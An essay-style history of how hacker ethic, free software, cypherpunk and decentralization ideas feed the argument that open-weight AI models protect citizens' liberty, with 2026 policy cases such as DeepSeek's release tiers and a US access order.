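# Free software, hacker and cypherpunk origins of the argument that open-weight AI protects liberty

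## Open-weight models and the argument that they protect citizens

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers that determine what it does, anyone can download and run. Supporters often defend such models on political grounds as well as commercial and scientific ones. They reason that if ordinary people have capable models of their own, no government or large company can decide alone who gets to use AI, read what people ask it, or switch it off. This is the liberty argument, and it has attracted people who agree on little else. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that government restriction of open models is currently a greater risk than the models' security. The ACLU of Oklahoma, an affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, carries an article that recommends open models on grounds of democracy and civil liberties.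 *Openness in AI development* (Franco Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, makes a similar case.

Between the 1960s and the 2010s, programmers developed most of the premises of the argument that open-weight models protect citizens. They developed them for source code, encryption and digital money, and model weights differ from all three in ways that matter to the argument.

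### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text cut into short pieces called tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model's architecture determines which multiplications and additions the computer performs and in what order. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Models have billions of them, and the largest have trillions, according to *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter on AI policy.

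A model's weights are learned through training rather than written by hand. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, measures how wrong each prediction was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the predictions become good. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

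Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. The computer loads them, calculates the probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training costs far more than inference. A developer may occupy thousands of specialised chips for months to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, whereas a small finished model will run on a laptop. The liberty argument depends on this gap, since one company can pay for the training and everybody with a copy can use the result. But the gap also means that most people who have a model could not train one themselves. They can fine-tune it, though, by briefly continuing the training on their own examples, which changes the model's behaviour at modest cost.

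### What the user receives

A hosted model runs on someone else's servers, and the user sends it text and gets text back over the internet. People call a model closed when its maker offers no other access, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The company can read or filter the user's requests, change the model overnight or close the account.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and read all its output probabilities. The maker need not disclose how it produced the weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) cautions that a model can be open-weight even if its training data, training code or licence would not meet an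 open-source standard.

People disagree about what that standard should be. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, issued version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data that cannot legally or practically be shared. Critics object to this exception, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the term "fully open source" for systems whose makers also publish the training data.

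| Release | What the user receives | What the user can do without the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | Answers over the internet | Nothing |
| Open-weight | Weights, tokenizer, architecture, code to run the model | Run it, fine-tune it, examine its workings |
| Open-source AI (Open Source Initiative) | All of that, the training code and a detailed description of the data | Also build a similar model, given the computing power |
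| Fully open | All of that and the training data | Also attempt to reproduce the model itself |

Many writers blur these rows by saying "open source" when they mean that the weights are free to download. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, call this usage misleading because it carries over assumptions about software that do not hold for models.

Confusing open-weight models with models people run themselves matters more to the liberty argument. A model is open-weight if its maker has published the weights, but a particular copy may still be hosted on someone else's servers. According to Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026), open-weight models account for around 80 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to models. Those users get a choice of suppliers and often a lower price, but their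 text still leaves their own machines. The figure is good evidence that people want open-weight models, but not that they run them at home.

### Six premises

The conclusion of the liberty argument is that widely held open-weight models protect citizens against state and corporate power. Most people who accept it infer that governments should not forbid the publication of weights or require a license for it. Writers seldom set out the full argument, which has six premises when assembled from its usual parts.

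1. Access should not depend on gatekeepers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told an American AI company that it would need a licence before any foreign national, its own non-citizen staff included, could use its newest models. Anuradha Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, a Sri Lankan software developer, gives this as his example of access that depends on somebody's permission.
2. Users can run the model themselves. A copy on the user's own hardware sends no questions to a company that might store them or hand them over. This is local inference.
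3. Users can study the model and change it. Hyperdimensional has the case of a historian whose archival documents contain racist language, which the content filters of the leading closed models handle badly. With the weights in hand, the historian could adapt a model to the work.
4. A community can keep the model going without its maker. If the company fails, changes its terms or loses interest, others maintain and improve the copies.
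5. Publication outlasts prohibition. When weights from Meta began to spread without its consent in 2023, the company at first fought to take them down. A few months later it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts.
6. Wide possession protects more than it endangers. People who defend themselves with open-weight models gain more from them than attackers do, or at least the spread of power is worth the harm.

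The premise about gatekeepers is a claim about how things ought to be. The premises about running, changing, maintaining and publishing models are claims of fact, and each could hold for some models but not others. A reader could accept all of these premises and still reject the conclusion, because a technology that is free, adaptable and impossible to recall might harm citizens more than it protects them.

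Opponents of open release also rely on the fact that publication cannot be undone, which makes that balance harder to strike. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones partly because, in words that Reason quotes, "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from a Brussels think tank, starts from the same point. It adds that users can strip out a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, and it judges present rules unequipped for the result. Whatever puts a copy on a dissident's laptop beyond the reach of a ban also protects a criminal's copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts decentralised power as a benefit of open weights but declines to generalise. It holds that some models might enable serious misuse if their makers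 published the weights, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their makers kept them closed. If that is right, the liberty argument needs to be made model by model, whereas its supporters usually make it for open weights as such.

### Four traditions

The earliest source of the argument is the hacker culture of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. From the late 1950s, students such as Peter Samson and Alan Kotok, and later Richard Greenblatt and Bill Gosper, programmed the institute's early computers. In his 1984 book *Hackers*, the journalist Steven Levy called their norms the "hacker ethic". The argument's premise about gatekeepers comes from the hackers' hostility to locked doors and to having to ask permission.

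Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, announced the GNU project for a free operating system in 1983 and founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985. Linus Torvalds began Linux in 1991. In 1998 Eric Raymond, Bruce Perens and others promoted "open source" as a more businesslike name for free software, and the Open Source Initiative began that year. The argument that open-weight AI protects liberty takes three of its premises from free software: users can run a program, they can study and change it, and a community can maintain it.

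Eric Hughes, Timothy May and John Gilmore began the cypherpunk meetings in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1992, a year after Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP. Hughes wrote *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in 1993. The open-weight argument takes from this group the premise that published work stays available even after it is banned. The group also supplied encryption as the hopeful example behind the premise about protection and danger, since encryption does favour the person defending a secret.

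The decentralization movements begin with Bitcoin, which someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described in 2008 and launched in 2009. Vitalik Buterin proposed Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, in 2013. In 2023 he proposed d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, partly in answer to the effective accelerationists (e/acc), who wanted all technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin wanted to speed up protective technology first, and he adapted the premise about protection and danger to a world with powerful AI.

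### The argument in late 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi, an open-weight model able to compete with the leading American closed models. Reason reports that the Trump administration considered forbidding American companies to run Chinese-made models. More than 150 companies signed a letter supporting open weights, which is on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026). The letter was mostly about industry and national leadership. The fullest recent statement of the argument that open weights protect citizens is *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, which Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, wrote for the Journal of Democracy in November 2026.

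Gladstein imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who must plan a protest overnight and needs an AI system's help. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal them. She may not be able to use one at all, because closed services generally require a credit card from a trusted bank. He argues that she avoids all these problems if she downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her laptop.

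Gladstein is largely right about privacy, because a computation on the dissident's own machine leaves no record on anyone else's. He goes too far in promising that she need not fear any leak, since police can seize her laptop or infect it. A state that filters the internet can also block the site that offers a model, so it is not quite true that no one can stop her from downloading one. Gladstein concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need, so the dissident needs good hardware as well as open weights.

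A second case concerns the supply of weights. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose downloadable models did much to make open weights popular, published a risk policy. Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, that the company will sort each unreleased model into one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattack, chemical and biological danger, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model in the lowest tier is weaker than the best open-weight model already available, and DeepSeek may publish it after ordinary safety checks. A model in the middle tier matches or beats that open-weight model but falls short of the frontier, and it needs further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee. DeepSeek will publish the weights of a frontier model only if its tests show a sufficient margin of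 safety.

A DeepSeek model approved for the website is not automatically approved for download, Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains, because the downloaded files do not include the filters on the company's servers. DeepSeek therefore tests candidates for download with those filters off. It says that it remains committed to open weights, and it has withdrawn nothing. Still, the policy shows a limit of the premise about publication, which covers only weights that somebody has already released. The maker still decides whether to release the next model. The threshold for the lowest tier also rises whenever a rival publishes a stronger model, which lets DeepSeek release more with less scrutiny.

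### Descent and resemblance

People who face similar obstacles can arrive at the same idea independently, and later admirers can credit it to earlier thinkers. The influence of one idea on another is documented only when a text cites its source. Without that, the evidence shows only that the ideas are similar.

The clearest documented link to free software is in the Open Source AI Definition, which grants the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. The Open Source Initiative states in a footnote that these "are derived from the Free Software Definition", a text about programs that the drafters rewrote for AI. Other writers name a predecessor without adapting a particular text. Nathan Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, trace open source to the free software movement of 1983 and argue that AI doesn't change the case for it. Weeraman starts from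 OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers kept their cryptographic work outside the United States to escape its export controls, and sees the same arrangement in the weights that French and Chinese companies now publish.

Such references show that a writer knows the precedent and claims it, but not that the history is accurate or that the comparison holds. Hyperdimensional, for instance, invokes the court fight over those export controls but dates the decision of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals to 1996. A district court ruled that year, and the appeals court ruled in 1999. Shreeharsh Kelkar (2026) raises a larger difficulty in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, arguing that free software set out to free computer users and ended up freeing developers. The practice of sharing code survived while its purpose changed, and he thinks that supporters of open weights have yet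 to decide whom they mean to free.

A cypherpunk of 1992 would have recognised Gladstein's dissident, alone with a machine that only she controls. But Gladstein bases the scene on his work with activists and cites no cypherpunk for it. He has also written a book in praise of Bitcoin, which makes a connection likely, but it is not documented.

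## The hacker ethic: open access and distrust of gatekeepers

In the late 1950s most people who used a computer never touched it. They handed punched cards to an operator and came back later for the results, a system called batch processing. At MIT's Computation Center, ropes marked how close an unauthorised person could get to the IBM 704. But MIT also had the TX-0, a government-funded machine that the military no longer needed, and students could sign up for an hour at its console. The hackers took the hours after midnight and waited in the next room in case somebody cancelled.

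The premise that gatekeepers should be distrusted goes back to the hackers' outlook, which Steven Levy summarized in six tenets in *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984) and illustrated with examples from life at MIT.

| Tenet (abridged) | At MIT |
|---|---|
| Access to computers should be unlimited and total | Members of the model railroad club raided storerooms at night for relays and diodes, and did not think of it as stealing |
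| All information should be free | Programmers left their tools on paper tape in a drawer by the console, for anyone to use or improve |
| Mistrust authority and promote decentralization | Hackers despised IBM, whose staff decided who could go near its machines |
| Judge hackers by their hacking, not by degrees, age, race or position | They accepted Peter Deutsch, who was twelve |
| You can create art and beauty on a computer | They competed to shorten a routine that printed decimal numbers, until one of them got it down to 46 instructions |
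| Computers can change your life for the better | They assumed that everybody would gain from using computers as they did |

Levy compiled this list himself, about a quarter of a century after the period it describes. He reports that the MIT hackers issued no manifestos and agreed on their precepts without debating them. In the preface to O'Reilly's later edition of *Hackers*, he calls the book "in no way a formal history". A writer who invokes the hacker ethic is therefore relying on one admirer's account of beliefs that a dozen or so young men took for granted.

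Their assumptions made sense around the TX-0. Only one person could run a program at a time, so a good tool in the drawer saved everyone else the hours of writing their own. The hackers watched each other work and knew who was competent. Their programs could hurt almost no one. Bob Wagner spent two or three months writing three thousand lines of code to make a computer imitate a desk calculator, did his homework on it, and got a zero. When Alan Kotok's chess program broke the rules, it only moved a pawn over another piece.

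The hackers' openness with one another also depended on outside money. According to a column on Levy's book in Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, MIT was unusual in having enough computers to spare a couple for people to play with. The Department of Defense funded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where the hackers worked in the late 1960s. When Vietnam War protesters gathered outside, steel barricades and electronic locks protected the hackers, even though they disliked locked doors.

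### The quarrel over GPT-2

AI researchers also had a habit of openness, routinely publishing their models along with their papers. OpenAI broke with it in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. It published only a version with 124 million weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company released a version with 355 million weights in May and then one with 774 million. It published the full model that November. OpenAI called this a staged release, and used the intervals to study how people might misuse the next version.

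An open letter asked OpenAI to publish everything. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied by challenging the letter's assumption that access to AI is good in itself, an assumption Levy's hackers would have thought too obvious to defend. It argued that how people use AI matters more as the systems grow more powerful.

Others objected that withholding the model did not work. MIT Technology Review reported researchers' view that several successful copies had already made withholding it moot. One critic, Vanya Cohen, who had only recently finished a master's degree, had built an open-source version himself. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body to which OpenAI belonged, nevertheless called the staged release a useful experiment. CNAS, a Washington security think tank, drew a lesson from the episode in *Artificial Intelligence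 Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019).

Connor Leahy, then a student, had also trained a copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it at full size. He called his essay on the subject "GPT-2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker". In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* he gave up the plan, after other researchers persuaded him that it would set a bad precedent. The copy turned out to be poor, so withholding it made little difference. The titles show that Leahy thought of himself as a hacker, but not that he had Levy's tenets in mind. The episode does resemble MIT in one respect, because a few people who took each other seriously settled a question of access by talking.

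### EleutherAI

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger successor, in 2020 and did not publish the weights for any size of the model. Outsiders could use it only through the company's servers, and some waited a long time for permission. That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, according to the history on EleutherAI's website. Leahy said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that it began as "something of a joke". The founders first called the group LibreAI, then renamed it EleutherAI after the Greek word for liberty.

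EleutherAI takes its name from the Greek word for liberty, but its founders gave a narrower reason for starting it. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who joined early, wrote in a statement to the US Senate that the founders believed withholding GPT-3 stifled innovation, particularly research on what such models can do, where they fail and how they are biased. Hackers had made the same complaint about machines kept behind ropes, which people could not take apart to learn from.

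The group's practice matches much of the rest of Levy's list. OpenAI would not release its training text, so members assembled their own collection, the Pile, and published it. They then published the weights of the models they trained on it. In EleutherAI (2021), a post for the group's first anniversary, the researcher Horace He writes that the group is full of people without traditional credentials. *EleutherAI: Going Beyond "Open Science"* (2022), a paper by the group's researchers about their methods, lists recruiting such people among the benefits of working in public. Members of the server also made art, and found that an image program made better pictures if they added the name of a video-game engine to the request.

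The anniversary post also contains the closest thing to a citation of the hacker tradition. One member calls the group an "AI hacking lab", and Biderman describes herself as "a hacker in the original sense of the word", meaning someone who enjoys finding clever ways around the limits of software. She does not mention Levy or MIT. Elsewhere, the post links the group to the cypherpunks, describing it as a "cypherpunk-esque experiment".

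Like the hackers, they worked on other people's machines. They needed permission to use hardware that few could afford, even though anyone could download the finished model. Leahy had free use of specialised chips through a research programme, and in January 2021 a cloud company, CoreWeave, agreed to supply more. CoreWeave charged no money but wanted thanks, a compact version of the finished model and publication of the weights. According to Biderman's announcement, the company was keen on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

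EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defended release by its consequences, whereas the TX-0 hackers had treated access as something nobody needed to justify. It argued that safety researchers without much money needed a large model to study, and that OpenAI had already done most of the damage by publishing a paper that showed how simple GPT-3 was to build. It also argued that well-funded organisations were building their own versions, so withholding the weights would stop only the people least able to do harm with them. This argument depends on the released model being no better than what dangerous actors can already get, which was plausible for EleutherAI's models because they were smaller than GPT-3.

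### The distrust of middle men

Levy's third tenet, the mistrust of authority, is the core of Daniel Jeffries's *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. Jeffries attacks proposals to license AI developers and to confine powerful models to company servers. His best argument is that an organisation that deserves trust today may not deserve it in ten years, because its people retire, quit or lose their jobs. He also cites Equifax, one of three American companies that hold most people's credit records. It leaked the personal information of about half the country and still holds those records.

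The example is good evidence that a failed custodian can stay in place. It is weaker support for open weights, because Equifax's failure was letting data out. It supports keeping one's data away from such companies more than giving everybody the model.

Jeffries's views resemble those of the TX-0 hackers. He praises software that people can take and use without asking permission, and says that nobody should need a doctorate or a job at one of a few companies to make a breakthrough in AI. But he traces his position to Linux, which he began working with in 1998. He later joined the Linux company Red Hat, remembers Microsoft's campaign against Linux, and now sees an old opponent coming back.

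### Why people run open models

Jeffries speaks for people who want to run their own models, many of whom gather on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's Llama models. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied the forum's discussions in *Open AI in the Wild*. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, and chose the 23 topics relevant to their research questions. From these they took the threads with the most comments. They report analysing 134 posts and 2,270 comments, but elsewhere in the paper they give the sample as 124 posts and 14,813 comments. One researcher labelled the passages by theme and reviewed the labels with the rest of the team.

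Members wanted models that stayed the same, because companies had changed hosted ones without notice and broken their work. They wanted to keep medical and other sensitive material off company servers. They also liked experimenting without usage fees. One had processed eight billion tokens for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400. Some wanted models without content filters for horror stories or erotic role-play. Eric Hartford, who makes such models, defends this freedom as a right of the computer's owner. Members weighed these benefits against the trouble of installing the software and the better performance of closed models.

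Lee and colleagues do not rank these motives, but they publish the number of passages under each label. Tinkering has 284, most of them about building tools. Cost has 144 and privacy 129. The labels closest to political liberty are censorship (34), independence from suppliers (28) and democratization (9), which total 71, about half the figure for cost. Counting privacy as a kind of liberty raises the total to 200, more than cost but less than tinkering.

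The counts are a rough guide to motives. Busier threads add more passages, the cost label includes people arguing that hosted models are cheaper, and the privacy label includes remarks that casual users don't care about privacy. Reddit's users also skew young and male, and the researchers had almost no information about who these members were. Politics comes up in 85 other passages about regulation, where members complain, for instance, that safety rules would hand AI to big corporations. Members seem to bring up liberty when someone proposes taking the models away, and to talk about projects, bills and private files when they explain why they use them.

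They also do not distrust every gatekeeper. Members knew that Meta released Llama for its own advantage, and many did not mind. One wrote that "it's not like Meta owes it to anyone" and wished people were more grateful. A TX-0 hacker might have said the same of the Department of Defense.

In *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls* (2012), the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman uses "hacker ethic" as shorthand for a mix of aesthetic and pragmatic imperatives that includes mistrust of authority, meritocracy and a belief in the beauty of computing. Christopher Kelty's *Two Bits* (2008) describes free software programmers as a "recursive public", people who build and maintain the tools and rules that hold them together. r/LocalLLaMA fits this description when its members repair the programs that run models, but less well when they wait for a company to release the next model.

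The idea that computers make citizens freer owes more to California than to MIT. In the 1970s, Californian activists argued that computing was a form of power that ordinary people should have. Levy's book calls both these activists and MIT's TX-0 programmers hackers. The MIT hackers were mostly annoyed by whoever controlled the machine, and most of them had no quarrel with the state that paid for it. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, which the Communications of the ACM column discusses, connects the Californian counterculture with cybernetic ideas from the early Cold War.

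### Peers and strangers

The hackers demanded access for people like themselves. They sorted one another into winners and losers by skill, and anyone who misused the TX-0 had to face the others in the room. People can use published weights without any peers watching. By its first anniversary EleutherAI was celebrating more than 100,000 downloads of its models, and its members can have known only a few of the people behind them. Levy hints at how the ethic treated outsiders when he calls the hackers' raids on storerooms for relays "a willful blindness". Those raids cost the relays' owners little, but a fraudster with a language model can cost strangers much more.

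Supporters of open weights can reply that gatekeepers also abuse their position or do the job badly. In its anniversary post, EleutherAI argued that companies selling models have a reason to play down the risks and to discourage outsiders from looking for them. EleutherAI's second-year retrospective gives an example of gatekeeping done badly. In July 2021, OpenAI released image generators that it believed could only produce pictures in a fixed set of categories. Six days later, a programmer known as RiversHaveWings had combined them with another model to draw pictures from written descriptions.

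The reply refutes the idea that a company's own judgement is enough, but it leaves open what should replace that judgement. Outside inspection, competition and guaranteed access for researchers would also check a gatekeeper, without making the weights public. The image generator example counts against both sides, because OpenAI misjudged its models, and anyone who publishes weights makes the same kind of judgement and cannot take the files back.

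Some hackers also became gatekeepers themselves. The Communications of the ACM column warns that contempt for rules, harmless enough in an obsessive programmer, is dangerous in executives such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who have the means to get round governments. If that is right, distrust of authority is a better guide now than it was at MIT, and it applies to companies that give models away as well as to those that sell access.

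The hacker ethic's suspicion of whoever controls the machine applies easily to hosted AI models, but its demand for unlimited access came from a setting where access could do little harm. EleutherAI saw this difficulty early. In the same post that defended publishing its own models, the group said it would not release a truly unprecedented one, such as a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might be capable of.

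## Running a model on your own machine

Steven Levy ended *Hackers* with a portrait of Richard Stallman, whom he called the last of the true hackers. Stallman had worked at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory since 1971 and could use its computers as much as he liked. Around 1980 Xerox gave the laboratory a laser printer that often jammed. Stallman had changed the software for an older printer so that when it jammed, everyone waiting for a job got a message and one of them would go and clear the paper. He could not do this with the new one because Xerox had supplied its program without the source code, the form in which people write and edit a program. He found a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had the source code, but the man refused to give him a copy because he had promised Xerox not to share it.

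Stallman had the access to a machine that the TX-0 hackers had wanted, but he could not change what his machine did. In *The GNU Manifesto* (1985) he explained why he was writing GNU and asked other programmers to help. Anyone who needed a change in GNU would be able to make it themselves or hire any programmer to make it, so users would not depend on whichever company owned the source code.

In the GNU Manifesto, Stallman aimed GNU at fairly powerful computers and left adapting it to smaller ones to whoever wanted it there, but within about ten years an ordinary personal computer could run a whole free operating system. Software freedom became practical for individuals largely because programs needed so little computing power that a person with the right to run one could nearly always do so.

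### Control over the program

Stallman's test for a free program took shape after the manifesto. It had three parts around 1990, and he then decided to state the freedom to run a program, which he had taken for granted. He thought it more basic than the rest, so he numbered it zero. Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, gives the four freedoms of a user:

0. To run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
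1. To study the source code and change it, so that the program does their computing as they wish.
2. To make and distribute exact copies.
3. To make and distribute copies of their changed versions.

The freedoms to run and change a program give each user control over their own copy. The freedoms to distribute copies give users control as a group, because somebody who cannot program can use a version that somebody else has fixed. If any of these four freedoms is missing, Stallman considers the program nonfree and its developer's power over users unjust. In his words, "If the users don't control the program, the program controls the users." His examples of this power include Amazon's ability to erase books from Kindles and the back door through which Microsoft can change Windows on a customer's computer.

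The choice is less stark than Stallman makes it. Most people who use free software could not repair it, and they control it only by choosing between versions that other people maintain. Users of proprietary programs can sometimes switch too. But when the user and the developer want different things, whoever controls the program gets their way, as Xerox did with the printer.

Stallman says that someone who writes a program and keeps it private wrongs no one, but that anyone who hands out copies must grant the four freedoms too. His argument therefore supports people who want to use published models and refuse the others, but it gives nobody a claim on weights that OpenAI or Anthropic has never released. EleutherAI's founders, by contrast, started from a complaint that OpenAI was withholding GPT-3. Stallman also extends the freedoms beyond software to other works that people use for practical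 purposes, such as recipes, fonts and circuit diagrams. Model weights would fit that list, though he does not mention them there.

### Someone else's server

When a program runs on a company's server, the user has no copy of it. In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, Stallman objects to this more strongly than to proprietary software. He first published the argument in Boston Review, using the industry's term, "Software as a Service". The GNU Project's record of changes to the essay (2013) shows that he replaced the term that June with "Service as a Software Substitute". He did so because people also used the old name for communication services and it did not explain what was wrong with the practice.

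Stallman's objection covers only computing that is the user's own, which he defines with a thought experiment. Suppose you had free programs for every part of a task, all the data you needed and computers as fast as you liked. If you could then do the whole task on those computers without contacting anyone else's, the task is yours and you should control it. Shopping online fails the test because a shop has to take part. Searching the web fails too, because the search company gathered the collection you are searching. His clearest example of a task that passes is translating a text.

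Most of what people ask a language model to do, such as drafting a letter, summarizing a document or correcting a program, is their own computing. With the weights and a fast enough machine, they can do it without involving anyone else. A chatbot that looks things up online is a mixed case because it combines the user's own computing with a search, which is a joint activity.

Stallman compares using someone else's server for one's own computing to running proprietary software that has both spyware and a universal back door. The user has to send the data, and the operator can change the program without asking. Someone with a nonfree program at least has a file to examine, however hard it is to read, while a server's user has no copy of the program. If the operator runs free software, the operator gains freedom but the user does not. Likewise, a person who sends questions to a company running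 an open-weight model has no more control over the computation than a ChatGPT user.

He makes two exceptions that matter for models too large to run at home. He says that trusting a friend's server may be all right for some jobs. He also accepts a rented server if the user decides what software runs on it, because the machine is then "virtually your computer" even though someone else owns the hardware. Data is less safe there than at home, but he treats that as a separate problem.

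He does not accept the lack of a good enough computer as an excuse, because someone who uses a company's server for that reason has still given up control. If there is no free program for a job, he thinks people should do without and help to write one. That advice was easy to follow for retouching a photo, because a free program existed. With language models it can mean accepting a much weaker tool, and few people will do that unless they are already committed to the principle.

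### The argument restated for models

Hartford's *Uncensored Models* (2023) gives four reasons for models without built-in refusals. One of them, he says, "is about ownership and control": "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He points out that his toaster, car and knife do what he wants, and asks why a model on his own computer should decide whether to answer him.

Hartford reaches much the same conclusion as Stallman for different reasons. Stallman's idea of control does not depend on owning the computer, so a user can have it on a rented server. Hartford's does, so it offers less to someone who rents. They also object to different things. Stallman worries about a developer who keeps power over a program after distributing it. The developer of a downloaded model has no such power, and Hartford objects to choices it made earlier, during training. Under the four freedoms, those choices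 would be a fault for the user to correct. Hartford cites neither Stallman nor the free software movement, so the similarity does not show that he drew on them.

Hartford's comparisons of models to cars and lighters only partly support his argument. Owners decide where their cars go, but traffic law limits how they drive, and American safety rules require manufacturers to make most lighters hard for children to use. An owner's right to direct a machine doesn't determine which machines a company may distribute to the public. Hartford thinks it is good that popular web chatbots refuse to explain bomb-making, and he tells users that they are responsible for what they do with his models. His argument is strongest when the owner bears the consequences, as with a novelist whose software refuses to write a murder scene.

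*Opensource AI Must Win* (Ahmad Osman, 2026) is more closely linked to free software. Osman writes that if people can only rent intelligence from a few closed institutions, the public "does not just lose software freedom. It loses ...". He does not define operational freedom, but he lists what he wants people to be able to do with AI systems without asking permission: study, build, repair, deploy, audit, adapt, teach, preserve and run them. He assumes readers know what software freedom is and says it is no longer enough, though he does not mention Stallman or the four freedoms.

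Software freedom in Stallman's sense is a set of permissions, and a licence can grant all of them to someone who has no computer. Operational freedom also requires the machine and enough money to run it, so Osman asks for AI that is "locally deployable" and "economically viable". He wants it to survive even if today's laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and publishers of open weights change direction or disappear. No household meets that standard, since nobody makes advanced chips at home, but the standard is useful as a list of what a person with a local model still depends on.

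V Buckenham, who makes software, gives a more modest version in *keep your models close*, describing a local model as a gift and a hosted one as rent. Buckenham's example is MacWhisper, a program that turns recordings into text with a speech model that OpenAI published. It sits in a folder like any other application, has no subscription, and will keep working if its maker goes out of business. Buckenham sees a moral problem with the gift, because the people whose writing went into such models never agreed to it. But a developer can build a small feature on a local model without paying for each use. Buckenham would add a tool that cuts subjects out of photos on those terms, but not if every cut cost money.

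The op-ed by Lambert and Xu has the fullest documented link between free software and the case for open-weight AI. They go back to the campus where Stallman worked and mention how hard it was to improve a printer when that meant dealing with a company like Xerox. But they use this history to argue that open source is good for education, innovation and competition. They mention in passing that a company that runs a model on its own equipment doesn't send its data elsewhere. They say almost nothing about a private person's control over a computer, which was Stallman's reason for telling the printer story.

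### Licences that restrict use

Freedom 0 covers any purpose, so a licence that rules out some purposes violates it. Meta's July 2023 licence for Llama 2 does so in several ways. Users must follow a policy that forbids, among other things, weapons development and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. They may not use the model's output to improve a competing language model. Any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needs separate permission. Meta later loosened the rule on output, but in January 2025 the Free Software Foundation still judged the Llama 3.1 licence nonfree.

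Moonshot's terms for its Kimi models were milder at first. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a standard permissive licence with an added condition, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K2" on its interface. This affects how a large firm presents its product but doesn't restrict what anyone uses the model for. A year later, Moonshot published Kimi K3 under its own licence, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the files.

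Stallman has argued that license conditions banning certain uses of a program would do little to stop the people they target. He also thinks the bans would pile up, since each author would ban something different and a system made of many programs would carry all the bans. Such conditions do have defenders, and a company may understandably not want to be associated with weapons.

Llama's licence bans some uses, but the ban may not affect a person at home, because Meta cannot see what happens on a laptop with no connection. The free software movement, however, wanted users to have a right to run software as they like, and here they can do so only because Meta cannot enforce the ban. A newspaper or a charity with a lawyer cannot plan its work around breaking the licence, and a government that wants to harass either one could use the breach against it.

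A fully permissive licence does not ensure that people can run a model on their own machines. The investor Tunguz (2026) notes in a survey of recent models that the company Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows use for any purpose. Almost nobody has a computer that can hold Inkling's 975 billion weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Weeraman's example of access by permission is a US government order concerning two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive work on computer security. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the government ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, wherever they were. According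 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

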